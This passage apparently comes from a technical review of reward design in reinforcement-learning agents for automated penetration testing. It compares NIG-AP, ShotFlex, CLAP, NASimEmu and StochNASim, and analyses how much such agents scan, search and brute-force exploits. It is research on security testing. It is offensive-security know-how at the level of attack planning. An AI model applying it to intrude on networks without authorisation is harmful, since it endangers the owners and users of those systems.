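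The expected gain is never negative, although the gain from a single result can be. This scan points to Windows 82% of the time, for a gain of 0.37 bits, and its expected gain over all its results is 0.21 bits. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which applies the same kind of reward to agents that look up documents, separates expected gain from realised gain for this reason. An agent rewarded for realised gain, as in NIG-AP, would lose reward for a scan that only partly corrected a mistaken belief.

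### The full reward and the learning rule

NIG-AP's update rule subtracts a cost from the information gain:

r = ΔH − r_cost, where r_cost = sigmoid(C × A)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is the vulnerability's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A is 70 if the vulnerability became public up to 60 days ago, 90 for up to two years, 50 for up to five years and 30 after that. Zhou and colleagues wanted the cost to prevent endless loops and guide the agent to good attack paths.

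The cost can do the first of these but hardly the second, because the products are so large that the sigmoid is almost always 1, so in practice every exploit costs the same. For example, a vulnerability with a score of only 1 that is more than five years old gives a product of 30, and sigmoid(30) differs from 1 by less than a trillionth. Zhou and colleagues give no score for scans, which use no vulnerability. A score of 0 would make a scan cost 0.5.

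The NIG-AP paper is also inconsistent about the cost. Its definition of the reward adds the cost, the update rule subtracts it, and the printed algorithm leaves it out. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm either, which affects how large the gain is relative to the cost. Identifying one of four operating systems gives a gain of 2 in base 2 but only 1.39 with natural logarithms.

An odd consequence follows from giving the agent a host's remaining entropy when it captures the host. Take the host with four possible operating systems, an exploit that works on all four, a scan that costs 0.5, and NIG-AP's discount factor of 0.9:

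| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Capture the host at once | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Scan it and leave it alone | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Scan it, then capture it | 1.5 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.6 |

The best plan is to scan the host without capturing it, because the scan leaves no entropy for the capture to remove. This follows from the published formulas, but Zhou and colleagues do not report such behaviour. A real host has many more unknown properties than one scan can reveal, and capturing it may give access to other hosts. But the reward has no term for reaching a target, so under this formula control is valuable only for the knowledge it brings.

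The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After an action earns r and leads to state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ is the discount factor. A neural network stores the estimates, and training begins with many random action sequences.

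This procedure deals with one host at a time. To attack a network, NIG-AP keeps a list of the hosts it has found and picks the action with the highest estimated long-run gain. If the list is empty, or no available action would yield any information, it scans for new hosts. The agent therefore searches for hosts according to a fixed rule, without weighing whether finding another one is worthwhile.

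### A Markov decision process with hidden facts

Zhou and colleagues call their model a Markov decision process, which has no hidden state, although their agent begins with no knowledge of the network. The states in the paper are facts about a machine, such as its version of Windows, an open port and whether the attacker has compromised it. If the agent could see those facts, as a Markov decision process assumes, the entropy would be zero from the start and no scan would earn a reward. Treating the agent's beliefs as the state could resolve the conflict, since a POMDP is equivalent to a Markov decision process over beliefs, but the paper does not define its states that way.

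### What the NIG-AP experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues built a test network of virtual machines modelled on a company network, with a public-facing area and an internal one separated by a firewall and a router. They took 1,798 possible actions from Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing toolkit. They also reproduced scanner-reported vulnerabilities that were false alarms or led nowhere, to see which planners would avoid them.

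The experiments compared six versions of NIG-AP with a POMDP solver and FF (Fast-Forward), a classical planner. One version used Q-learning, and the other five used methods such as value iteration, which calculate a policy from estimated probabilities of each action's outcomes. The POMDP solver took 5.6 seconds for one host and 27.4 seconds for two, and could not handle three. With four hosts, the Q-learning version of NIG-AP took about a third of a second and the other versions took at most 0.015 seconds.

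That comparison is weak because Sarraute and colleagues had already solved larger problems, and Zhou and colleagues cite Sarraute's decomposition for big networks but did not test it.

They also measured effectiveness, the share of states in which a planner's policy contains the correct action. For this test they limited the planners to ten exploits.

| States | NIG-AP with Q-learning | Other versions of NIG-AP | POMDP | FF |
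|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.75 | None | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 to 0.63 | None | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.50 | None | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.43 to 0.57 | None | 0.10 |

Five of the six versions clearly did better than FF, which scored 0.10, the same as choosing at random among ten exploits if one is right. But the Q-learning version, which uses the paper's algorithm, was no better than FF at 15 states and fell to zero at 16. Zhou and colleagues put NIG-AP's lowest effectiveness at about 0.36, which fits the other versions but not this one. NIG-AP's advantage seems to come more from planning with estimated probabilities than from learning by trial and error.

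The aim was to find all attack paths, but the paper does not report how many paths any planner found. In networks with two hosts per subnet, the total time for a test grew exponentially with the number of subnets and became unacceptable at around eight. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible paths, which includes a factorial. Four subnets can be visited in 24 orders and eight in 40,320. An attacker that needs only one path avoids most of the work of finding them all.

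NIG-AP also generated less traffic than FF (190 packets per second versus 260). These rates do not measure how many hosts either planner scanned or how many of those hosts mattered.

### Too much information and too little

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) does count scans, but in problems unrelated to network attack. A rho-POMDP is a POMDP that also rewards the agent for the state of its beliefs, in this case for expected information gain. In one task, the agent must find a target among 36 tiles. Each scan reduces its reward by 1 and gives information about a group of tiles with 80% accuracy. The agent then picks a tile, gaining 10 if it is right and losing 50 if it is wrong.

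With a weight of 1 on information gain, the agent made 14.8 scans on average and its return was −21.1. With a weight of 100, it made 33.4 scans and found the target 98.4% of the time, but its return fell to −24.3 because the extra scans lowered the return more than the added accuracy raised it. Another agent, rewarded for information gain but not for picking the right tile, picked at chance level because its reward didn't depend on which tile it picked.

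On a grid of 64 tiles, an agent with an information reward weighted at 1 succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an agent without one. Both agents looked only two steps ahead, too few to see that several scans together would identify the target. A modest information reward makes up for this short horizon. The same argument supports NIG-AP's reward in a network where the target is many steps away. However, it supports adding information gain to a reward for the target, not replacing that reward.

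The weight on information has no natural setting in a network attack, because target values and bits are in different units. Cooper and Velasquez derive a weight of 1 from a theory of inference, but a weight of 0.5 sometimes earned the most reward on their tasks. In NIG-AP, only the unchosen base of the logarithm and the cost of about 1 per exploit set the weight.

### Surveillance routes: exploration with a price

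Huang, Cody and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain*, gave their agent a task consisting only of reconnaissance. The agent begins with control of one host and has to identify every service on a target host. They use the term "surveillance detection route" for the path an attacker takes through a network to gather information while limiting its exposure. They wanted to show defenders which routes an attacker might take before an attack.

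The reward has three parts:

- The agent earns 1 for each service it discovers on any host.
- It earns 100 when it has discovered all the services on the target.
- It loses between 1 and 6 for an action, depending on the type of service involved and on whether the action is a scan or an exploit. A scale factor multiplies this penalty to represent a more cautious attacker.

If the penalty applies once per scan, a scan in the lowest category breaks even at a scale of 1 by finding one service. At a scale of 11, it has to find more than 11 services to be worthwhile in itself.

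Before training, the agent tries actions in a warm-up phase without learning from them. If a scan of a host brings a positive net reward, the algorithm can add that host to the agent's goals, with a reward of 100, the same as the target's. It adds at most one host per subnet, the one with the highest reward, because controlling one host is enough to learn about the services in its whole subnet. A higher penalty scale leaves fewer hosts with a positive reward, so the agent starts training with fewer goals.

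The table gives the number of services the agent explored and the number of hosts it controlled, for three different targets.

| Penalty scale | Target in subnet 3 | Target in subnet 8 | Target in subnet 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 services, 6 hosts | 207 services, 6 hosts | 207 services, 6 hosts |
| 3 | 166 services, 5 hosts | 166 services, 5 hosts | 166 services, 5 hosts |
| 5 | 102 services, 2 hosts | 134 services, 4 hosts | 134 services, 3 hosts |
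| 11 | 72 services, 2 hosts | 104 services, 3 hosts | 104 services, 2 hosts |

Raising the penalty scale from 1 to 11 cut the number of services by half or more. The target's location affected this number only at the highest scale, so at the two lower scales the agent was surveying the network and reaching the target along the way. Huang and colleagues write that the agents with low penalties "explored several networks unnecessarily", while those with high penalties took the most direct path.

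At a low scale, the warm-up phase sets additional goals worth 100 each, and the agent has to explore other subnets to reach them, so this exploration is unnecessary only for reaching the original target. Raising the scale both increases the penalty for each action and removes goals before training begins. Huang and colleagues did not run the warm-up at one scale and the training at another, so their results cannot separate the effect of larger penalties from the effect of having fewer goals.

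Some of the excess came from poor learning. With the target in subnet 3 and a scale of 3, the simplest agent took over two high-penalty hosts when it needed only one, although a lower-penalty alternative was available. Huang and colleagues also compared two designs that divide the work between a neural network that learns the layout and one that chooses actions. The version trained with PPO converged in under ten minutes, while the version trained with the older A2C algorithm took more than thirty.

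They compare a scale of 1 to hurried or inexperienced attackers and a scale of 11 to state-backed groups, but offer no data on human attackers to support this. Their point about incentives is still reasonable: attackers with the same interest in the network will scan very different amounts depending on the penalty for scanning.

The formal model is again a Markov decision process, but that is less of a problem here. The agent earns a point for marking a service as discovered, whether or not the result was uncertain, similar to NASim's bonus for each host. By contrast, NIG-AP would give no reward for a service the agent could already predict with certainty.

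### Rewards for progress and for variety

*ShotFlex* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the agent for its assessment of each host, but the assessment concerns the host's worth. A successful exploit earns the host's asset score, from 1 for a temporary machine to 9 for a database server, multiplied by a score of up to 10 for how exploitable the vulnerability is. A failed exploit loses the same amount. The agent also receives a bonus for entering a subnet for the first time.

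ShotFlex has no scan action, because Yu and colleagues assume that someone has already investigated the next host. It rewards progress and valuable captures rather than knowledge of the network, but these rewards can still lead an agent off the path to its target. A successful exploit gains as much as a failed one loses, so attacking another host has a positive expected reward whenever the exploit is more likely to succeed than fail, ignoring the subnet bonus and any later effects.

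Yu and colleagues limited paths to three, four and seven hosts on networks of 5, 10 and 20 hosts, and ShotFlex chose paths of the maximum length each time, which fits that arithmetic. On the largest network it captured two machines in each of the three inner subnets. They explain that longer paths score higher, and they consider this behavior acceptable in a penetration test, where the attacker wants assets as well as the target. ShotFlex found its paths in under 20 milliseconds on average, while an exhaustive search of the 20-host network took 77 seconds.

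CLAP, a method that rewards variety, first appeared in the preprint *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (Yang and Liu, 2022). It keeps a record of the actions the agent has already taken in an episode. A layer of the neural network combines this record with the agent's current preferences, and training penalises the agent for giving a high probability to actions it has used before. This is meant to imitate a human tester who, after entering a new subnet, concentrates on what is new there.

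CLAP also gives the agent a curiosity bonus through random network distillation. One neural network, with fixed random weights, turns each observation into a set of numbers, and another learns to predict those numbers. The bonus is the prediction error, so it is large for observations unlike those the agent met earlier in training. This rewards novelty rather than the reduction in uncertainty that NIG-AP rewards. An agent trained on many similar networks may find nothing novel in a new one, even though it doesn't know which services the hosts run.

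More varied behaviour does not necessarily require more actions. Yang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Behaviour-diverse automatic penetration testing* (2025) that CLAP used nearly 35% fewer attack operations than earlier methods and could handle networks of up to 500 hosts. Avoiding repetition saves effort when a repeated action would give the same result, but it could discourage useful repeat scans when a defender keeps changing the network, as in Schwartz and colleagues' model.

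In one CLAP experiment, Yang and Liu rewarded the agent separately for reaching its targets in few actions and for gaining privileged access to hosts across the network, a trade-off they call "depth vs breadth". They trained agents with different weights on the two objectives, and some attacked more directly while others spread more widely. The designer's weights determine how far each agent spreads, without changing what it knows about the network.

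## NASimEmu: searching when the number and place of targets are unknown

Yang and Liu's agents spread through a network when the designer's weights favoured it. NASimEmu, which Janisch and colleagues built on top of NASim, does not reward breadth. An agent receives a small penalty for each step and a reward only when it takes privileged control of a sensitive host, so it earns nothing for finding a host or capturing an ordinary one. If a well-trained agent still probes widely, the most likely reason is that it doesn't know how many targets there are or where they are.

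NASimEmu also removes cues that could reveal the number of targets. An episode continues until the agent chooses to end it, as in Sarraute and colleagues' 2012 model. The agent's observation covers only the hosts found so far, so its size does not reveal how many hosts exist. NASimEmu also shuffles the host and subnet numbers at the start of each episode so that an agent cannot memorise where the targets are.

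In the log that Janisch and colleagues published, every action subtracts 1 from the reward and a sensitive host adds 100. Checking a host takes two actions, a service scan and an exploit, because any access is enough to see whether the valuable file is there. Only a sensitive host needs a third action, privilege escalation. If exploits always work, a host with probability s of being sensitive is worth checking when 99s > 2, which means s above about 2%. With rewards like these, an agent with no other information should check nearly every host.

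### One hidden target among ten hosts

This illustrative example does not come from the NASimEmu paper. A network has n = 10 hosts. With probability q = 0.5, exactly one of them is sensitive, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Otherwise, none is sensitive. Checking a host always reveals whether it is sensitive and subtracts 4 from the total reward. Finding the sensitive host adds 100.

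Before the search, the chance that a particular host holds the target is q/n. The chance that the first k hosts are all empty is 1 − qk/n. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next host holds the target, after k empty ones:

P(next host) = q ÷ (n − qk)

There are n − k hosts left, so the chance that a target exists is n − k times the chance that a given remaining host is the target, or q(n − k) ÷ (n − qk).

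| Empty hosts so far | Chance that a target exists | Chance that the next host holds it | Expected reward from the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 6 | 29% | 7.1% | 7.1 |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1 |

The two probabilities move in opposite directions. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through the same problem with a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

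An agent that starts searching will stop only when it finds the target or runs out of hosts. If it planned to stop earlier, after some number of empty hosts, the last check in that plan must have been worth making, or the agent would have stopped sooner. But the next check carries the same penalty and has a better chance of success, so it must be worth making too. The agent checks all ten hosts when there is no target and 5.5 on average when there is one, for an overall average of 7.75. Its expected return is 50 − 4 × 7.75 = 19.

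An attacker with full knowledge would check only the target, if there was one, for an average of half a check. The other 7.25 checks are off-path probing. If the agent knew whether a target existed but not where, it would skip the search half the time and check an average of 5.5 hosts the other half, so only 2.25 checks on average would be off the path. About two thirds of the off-path probing in this example therefore comes from not knowing whether a target exists.

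A search can be worthwhile even if its first check loses reward on average. With a penalty of 6 per check, the first check loses 1 on average, but the whole search gains 50 − 46.5 = 3.5. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never begin. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) gives a two-box example in which a searcher planning two steps ahead gives up, although a three-step search would be worthwhile.

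Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, prove a stronger result for a researcher choosing among infinitely many possible projects, of which at most one can succeed. Even if each project costs more than the last, without limit, a researcher who starts searching should not stop unless a project succeeds. The search only gets slower and slower. They warn that an outsider who sets a deadline may cut off a search that looks excessive but is still worth continuing. A network has a limited number of hosts, but the warning still applies to anyone who takes a long run of empty hosts as proof that an agent is scanning irrationally.

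### Several targets, or none

Suppose instead that each of the ten hosts is sensitive independently, with probability s = 0.05. (This and the next case are again illustrations.) The expected number of targets is still 0.5, and the expected reward from the first check is still 5. But the result of one check now gives no information about the other hosts, so finding a target no longer ends the search. The agent should check every host for which s times the reward exceeds the cost, which here means all ten. If each check cost 6, the agent should check none.

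NASimEmu's own networks fit neither case very well. Some have no sensitive hosts and others have several, and the agent doesn't know which kind it is in. Suppose that half of all networks have none, and that in the other half each host is sensitive with probability 0.1. After k empty hosts, the chance that the next one is sensitive is

P(next host) = 0.1 × 0.9^k ÷ (1 + 0.9^k)

This falls as k rises, because each empty host is evidence that the whole network is empty. After four empty hosts, the next check earns 3.96 on average, slightly less than its cost of 4. The agent should still continue, because finding a target would prove that it is in the better kind of network, where every remaining host is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Working backwards from the last host shows that the agent should stop after seven empty hosts, leaving three unchecked.

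| Where targets can be | Next host, at the start | Next host, after six empty ones | Best rule | Hosts checked on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, in half of networks | 5% | 7.1% | Stop on success or after all ten | 7.75 |
| Each host independently | 5% | 5% | Check all ten | 10 |
| Several possible, but only in half of networks | 5% | 3.5% | Give up if the first seven are empty | 7.8 |

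All three rows have the same average number of targets and the same odds of finding one on the first host. They differ only in the belief about how targets are distributed, which determines whether an agent should be more willing, equally willing or less willing to keep searching after a failure. Benkert and Letina draw a similar contrast between their never-ending search and the standard models of a single uncertain project, in which the searcher grows more pessimistic with each failure and eventually stops.

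### Four networks, one of them empty

Janisch and colleagues designed four scenarios, each of which generates many random networks with the same layout:

- **One subnet.** A single public-facing server leads to a subnet of user machines. Nothing is sensitive.
- **Two subnets.** The server also leads to a second subnet, where the sensitive hosts are.
- **Three subnets.** This adds a database subnet, with a high chance of sensitive hosts, that the agent can see only after attacking the user subnet.
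- **User entry.** The layout is the same as with three subnets, but the attack begins in the user subnet.

A user machine with nothing on it is not on the path to a target in the two-subnet network, but it is on the path to the database machines when there are three subnets. The agent can tell which network it is in only by capturing a user machine and running a subnet scan from it, so it has good reason to do this once, even if the scan finds nothing. An agent that knew the layout would skip this step in the two-subnet network.

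In the one-subnet network, the best policy is to terminate as soon as the agent recognises where it is. If the only alternative is the two-subnet network, this takes three actions: scan the server, capture it and run a subnet scan. If only one new subnet appears, the agent has nothing to gain by continuing. Janisch and colleagues state that their agents could not do this, and they included the scenario partly as a challenge for later agents. Learning when to stop is probably hard with these rewards, because an untrained agent that captures nothing loses 20 points over 20 steps but almost nothing if it stops at once. Training could therefore converge on a policy of always stopping immediately, before the agent has discovered that some networks contain targets.

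NASimEmu ends every episode after 20 steps, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop. After three actions spent getting in and looking around, it has 17 left, enough to scan and enter eight ordinary hosts. The small networks have subnets of one to three and two to five hosts, so the agent could check one of each completely. The medium networks have subnets of four to six and six to ten hosts, so one of each holds at least ten hosts, more than the agent has time to check. The limit therefore makes the choice of hosts matter, and it also caps how much of a network even the most wasteful agent can probe.

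### How clues narrow the search

The agent does have some information about where to look. In every scenario, all the sensitive hosts run a database service, and some ordinary hosts run it too. A host without the service cannot be a target. For a host that has it, Bayes' rule raises the chance from s to

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)f)

where f is the share of ordinary hosts that run the service. With made-up values of s = 0.1 and f = 0.25, the chance triples to 31%. Take ten such hosts. Without the clue, the agent would scan and enter all of them, nine of which are ordinary on average. With it, the agent still scans all ten but enters only 3.25, of which 2.25 are ordinary.

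So the database service clue cuts break-ins by two thirds. It does not cut scanning, because the agent has to scan a host to see the clue, and it can even increase it. At the costs in the published log, if the agent breaks into every host it scans, a host is worth scanning when its chance of being sensitive exceeds 2.0%. If the agent breaks in only when it sees the database service, the threshold falls to 1.3%, so hosts between the two figures become worth scanning.

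Subnet membership differs in that the agent learns it when it first finds a host, before scanning it for services. Suppose the agent finds two new subnets and knows that one has no sensitive hosts, but not which one. Each host in the other has a 50% chance of being sensitive, so every host starts with a 25% chance. If the agent enters one host and finds nothing, the chance drops to 17% for the other hosts in that subnet and rises to 33% for those in the other subnet. A few more results could let the agent leave a whole subnet unscanned.

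Ross proves a rule for using such odds when the reward is the same everywhere and only one object is hidden. At each point, the searcher should either stop or look in the box with the highest αp/c, where p is the chance that the object is there, α is the chance that a search of the right box finds it, and c is the cost of looking. A clue changes p and so changes the order of the search. It also makes stopping early more sensible, because the boxes left until last have the worst odds for their cost.

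An agent can use a clue on an unfamiliar network only if it can apply what it learned about one host to another. Janisch and colleagues compared two neural networks trained with PPO. The first was a common design with fixed inputs for up to 30 hosts, which has to learn what the database service means separately for each position. The second applied the same calculation to every host, however many there were, and had 4,684 adjustable parameters, compared with 77,294 for the first.

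Both designs were trained on small one- and two-subnet networks and tested on medium networks of the other two types, and the experiment was then repeated with the sizes swapped. On the kinds of network they had trained on, the two designs reached similar rewards per step. On the new kinds, the shared design did better in both experiments, averaged over six runs. The swap matters because small training networks leave many of the fixed design's 30 positions unused, which would have handicapped it unfairly. Neither design had any memory or any information about how subnets connect, so neither could properly distinguish the scenarios. A subnet scan that finds nothing leaves the observation unchanged, so an agent without memory cannot tell that it has already run the scan.

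### A run on virtual machines

Janisch and colleagues also moved an agent with the shared design from the simulator to the emulator, where it captured a sensitive host in 18 actions (numbered 0 to 17 in the paper). The agent scanned the public-facing server, captured it and ran a subnet scan, which revealed four hosts in two subnets. It scanned one of them, got in on the third attempt and found nothing sensitive. It then scanned a host in the other subnet and found a database service. It broke in on the second attempt, saw the valuable file and escalated its privileges to read it.

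The log includes the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come.

| Latest event | Estimated future reward |
|---|---|
| Start | 6.26 |
| Server captured | 7.10 |
| Four new hosts found | 11.46 |
| One host scanned, no database service | 6.47 |
| That host captured, nothing sensitive | 6.28 |
| Another host scanned, database service present | 12.98 |
| That host captured, sensitive file seen | 16.02 |

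The final estimate is far below the 100 points listed for the file, so the training rewards were probably on a smaller scale, but the changes are still informative. Finding four hosts raised the estimate by more than 4, although discovery earned no reward, because any of them might have been a target. Seeing the database service doubled the estimate. Scanning the first host lowered it sharply, and capturing that host barely changed it. This makes sense because the host could not have been sensitive without the database service, so the agent did not need to break in to find out.

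Eleven of the 18 actions targeted the two hosts in the wrong subnet. One was a successful scan, one was a successful break-in, two were failed attempts at the same break-in, and seven were process scans, which do nothing in NASimEmu because it has no local processes to find. The agent repeated actions because it has no memory. If an action leaves the observation unchanged, the agent's preferences also stay the same, and it may well choose that action again. Repetition helped when an exploit failed for no clear reason, since a second or third try worked, but repeating the process scans only wasted time.

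Janisch and colleagues suggest that the agent moved to the other subnet because it had recognised the first as the user subnet. That may be right, but two of the three hosts it had not yet examined were in the other subnet, so a random choice among them would have gone there two times in three. The database clue has better support, because in a separate simulated run the agent scanned several hosts in the sensitive subnet one after another and attacked those that ran the service.

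The emulated network may also have contained a subnet that the agent missed. The main text describes two subnets, but the appendix describes three. The agent found five of the eight machines it was meant to attack, which fits the three-subnet version, with three database machines hidden behind the user subnet. If so, the way to reach them was through the user machine the agent had captured. The agent had not run a subnet scan from that machine by the time the log ends. It had trained only on networks where such a scan finds nothing.

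### The stopping problem since 2023

Janisch and colleagues list the best point to stop as a question for future work, and it still seems to be open for networks like theirs. Researchers have made more progress on generalisation. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on five versions of an office network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Agents that had learned to rely on the addresses failed when these changed, which supports NASimEmu's practice of shuffling them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also trains agents for unfamiliar settings, but gives them a single known target host, at most 100 steps and a reward of 100 for gathering information about that host, so they never have to decide whether anything is left to find.

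Other work covers parts of the problem. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) treats an intrusion as a game in which attacker and defender each choose when to act. It does not model which action they take, which an attacker searching for targets also has to choose. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a place that the searcher cannot search, much as sensitive hosts in NASimEmu are sometimes out of reach. The best order of search was already known for that problem, but the best stopping rule was known only under certain conditions. The problem is hard because a search can overlook the object, so a failed search makes that place less likely without ruling it out.

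dos Santos proposes a stopping rule for a smaller decision, whether a suspected weakness is real. The system tests the weakness repeatedly and updates its probability after each response. It stops when the probability rises above an upper threshold or falls below a lower one. Weak evidence can add up: starting from even odds, three independent results that would each raise the probability to 60% together raise it to 77%.

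The same rule would not always work if applied to whether any targets exist. In the example with one hidden target, a lower threshold of 20% would stop the agent too early, after eight empty hosts, when the next check is worth 8.3 and carries a penalty of 4. In the example where half of all networks are empty, a threshold of one third on the chance of being in the better kind of network correctly stops the agent after seven.

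## StochNASim: the same reward, different amounts of scanning

The NASimEmu agent repeated useless scans because it had no memory. How much an agent scans therefore depends on what it can remember as well as on what a scan is worth. Simon, Libin and Mees tested the effect of memory by training five agents on the same kind of network with the same rewards, each with a different way of remembering what it had seen. Three of the five finished their attacks about equally fast, but one of these three scanned more than any other agent and another hardly scanned at all.

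### Networks of five to eight hosts

StochNASim generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode, with new operating systems, services and processes. One host sits in the public-facing subnet, one in the sensitive subnet, and the rest in user subnets of at most five hosts each. Two hosts are sensitive, and the agent has to gain full control of both.

A sensitive host is worth 100 and an ordinary one 5. Each scan subtracts 1 from the reward, and each exploit or privilege escalation subtracts 3. Exploits and escalations work 90% of the time if they fit the host. The reward rule is otherwise the same as NASim's, including its discovery bonus. An agent has little reason to capture an ordinary host for its own sake, because the exploit and escalation subtract at least 6 in total and the host adds only 5.

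The agents can also learn roughly where the targets are. Four of the five did best on networks with seven hosts. Simon, Libin and Mees explain that the seventh host always takes the last place in a full user subnet, so an agent can learn to head for it. An eighth host goes into a new subnet, and most of the agents did worse on networks with eight hosts. Unlike agents in NASimEmu, agents in StochNASim always have two targets, in fairly predictable places. They mostly lack knowledge of the software on each host.

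### A result that disappears after one step

Each observation in StochNASim contains only the result of the latest action. If the agent scans one host for its operating system and then scans another host, the new observation doesn't include the first result.

A second problem is that the simulator uses 0 for two things. A service appears as 1 if the scan finds it, and as 0 if the scan rules it out or the agent has never looked for it. Simon, Libin and Mees chose this rule because real scanning tools report what they find, and human testers keep notes to make up for it.

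All five agents learn with PPO and differ in what they keep:

| Agent | What it can use when choosing an action |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | The latest observation |
| Frame stacking | The latest few observations (eight worked best) |
| Accumulated record | The latest observation and a record of everything found so far |
| LSTM (long short-term memory) | A compressed summary that the neural network updates at every step |
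| Transformer-XL | A long window of earlier steps, from which the network learns to pick out what matters |

The accumulated record is the simplest of these to build. It is a table with the same layout as an observation, and at each step every entry takes the larger of its old value and its new one:

recordₜ = max(recordₜ₋₁, observationₜ)

A 1 therefore stays in the table for the rest of the episode. This also removes most of the confusion about zeros. StochNASim has two services, and no host runs both, so once the table has a 1 for a host's first service, the agent can infer that the host does not run the second. Only a scan that finds nothing leaves the table unchanged.

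The agent sees the latest observation alongside the record. If it saw only the record, an action that revealed nothing new would leave its view unchanged. Janisch and colleagues trained an agent that had this problem.

### Five agents and their scans

Simon, Libin and Mees ran 250 tuning trials for each method, then trained it five times from different random seeds, for five million steps each time. They tested the agents regularly on 100 newly generated networks.

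| Agent | Training steps to converge | Length of an attack | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated record | About 1 million | 15 to 20 actions | Scan a host, then choose the attack that fits |
| Transformer-XL | About 2 million | 15 to 20 actions | Try every exploit in turn, then every escalation |
| Frame stacking | About 4 million | 15 to 20 actions | Try exploits in turn, but choose escalations that fit |
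| LSTM | About 4 million | Almost twice as long | Scan, but make poor use of the results |
| Plain PPO | About 4 million | Much longer | Spread its actions over all types |

The three fastest agents earned between 140 and 180 points per attack. The one with the accumulated record earned the most and devoted the largest share of its actions to scans. The agent with frame stacking scanned little, and more than half of its actions were exploits.

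These figures are shares of each agent's actions rather than total counts. Plain PPO spread its actions fairly evenly over the types, and four of the six useful types are scans. Since its attacks were also much longer, it probably ran more scans per attack than the agent with the record. An agent that loses each scan result after one step has to repeat scans, so heavy scanning can come from poor memory as well as careful preparation.

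There is less evidence on behaviour than on speed. Simon, Libin and Mees recorded 50 episodes using only the best agent from each method, with the same sequence of networks for all five agents. A Transformer-XL agent from a different training run might have learned to scan.

The agents' objectives also differed slightly, because the discount factor was tuned separately for each method. Delaying a 100-point reward by one step reduces its discounted value by 3 points at plain PPO's factor of 0.97, but by only 0.1 at frame stacking's 0.999. This does not seem to explain the differences in scanning, because the frame-stacking agent lost almost nothing by taking time to scan, yet it scanned much less than the agent with the record.

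### Why brute force survives

The brute-force agent loses little by not scanning, as a simple calculation illustrates. The calculation treats every combination of software as equally likely and ignores that exploits can fail at random. With two operating systems and two services, a host has four possible combinations, and a different exploit fits each one. An agent that tries the exploits in turn needs one to four attempts, 2.5 on average, at an average cost of 7.5. An agent that first scans for the operating system and the service needs two scans and one exploit, at a cost of 5.

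Scanning saves 2.5 points per host, which is small beside a reward of 100. It also takes longer, with three actions instead of 2.5.

The same approach can cover a whole attack. Suppose the agent has to take full control of three hosts: the public-facing server and the two targets. It also has to find the right escalation on each host, again from four possibilities, and attacks that fit now fail 10% of the time. An agent that tries everything in turn goes through its list again after such a failure.

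| | Scan first | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per host | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Cost per host | 9.7 | 17.7 |
| Actions for three hosts | 16 | 18 |
| Cost for three hosts | 29 | 53 |

Brute force loses 24 more points over the whole attack but takes only two more actions. This fits the published results, in which the three best agents needed similar numbers of actions but earned different rewards. Reporting only the length of the attacks would have hidden the difference in behaviour.

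The real saving may be smaller than in this calculation. By default, NASim generates networks in which hosts tend to run similar software. If StochNASim keeps that setting, an exploit that worked on the first host is a good first guess for the second, so scanning the second host gives less new information.

Twenty-four points out of about 200 should still be enough to favour scanning in the end, so the training process probably matters too. An agent that has learned to try exploits in a fixed order ignores scan results, so it loses a point and uses up a step each time it scans. Training then teaches it to stop scanning, so it never learns to use the results. To improve, it would have to start scanning and start choosing exploits based on the results at the same time.

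The accumulated record may avoid this trap because it stores what the agent has found on the hosts but not whether earlier actions succeeded. After several failed exploits, the agent can see that the latest one failed but cannot tell from the record which others it has tried. If it picked among the four exploits at random each time, it would need four attempts on average, for a total action cost of 12, against 5 with scans. Frame stacking and Transformer-XL let an agent count its recent failures, which is enough for it to try the exploits in order. Simon, Libin and Mees do not offer this explanation, but it follows from how they built the record. It would mean that the record encourages scanning partly by making brute force harder.

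Brute force also depends on having few exploits to try. The next table extends the first calculation, again without random failures, to hosts that each run one of several services.

| Operating systems and services | Possible exploits | Cost of trying in turn | Cost with two scans | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 3 and 10 | 30 | 46.5 | 5 | 41.5 |

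With thirty exploits, an agent that doesn't scan would lose almost half the value of a target on each host. Simon, Libin and Mees acknowledge that two operating systems and two services are few compared with real networks, and say they kept the numbers low to make tuning practical. Their brute-force result may therefore not hold for larger sets of software.

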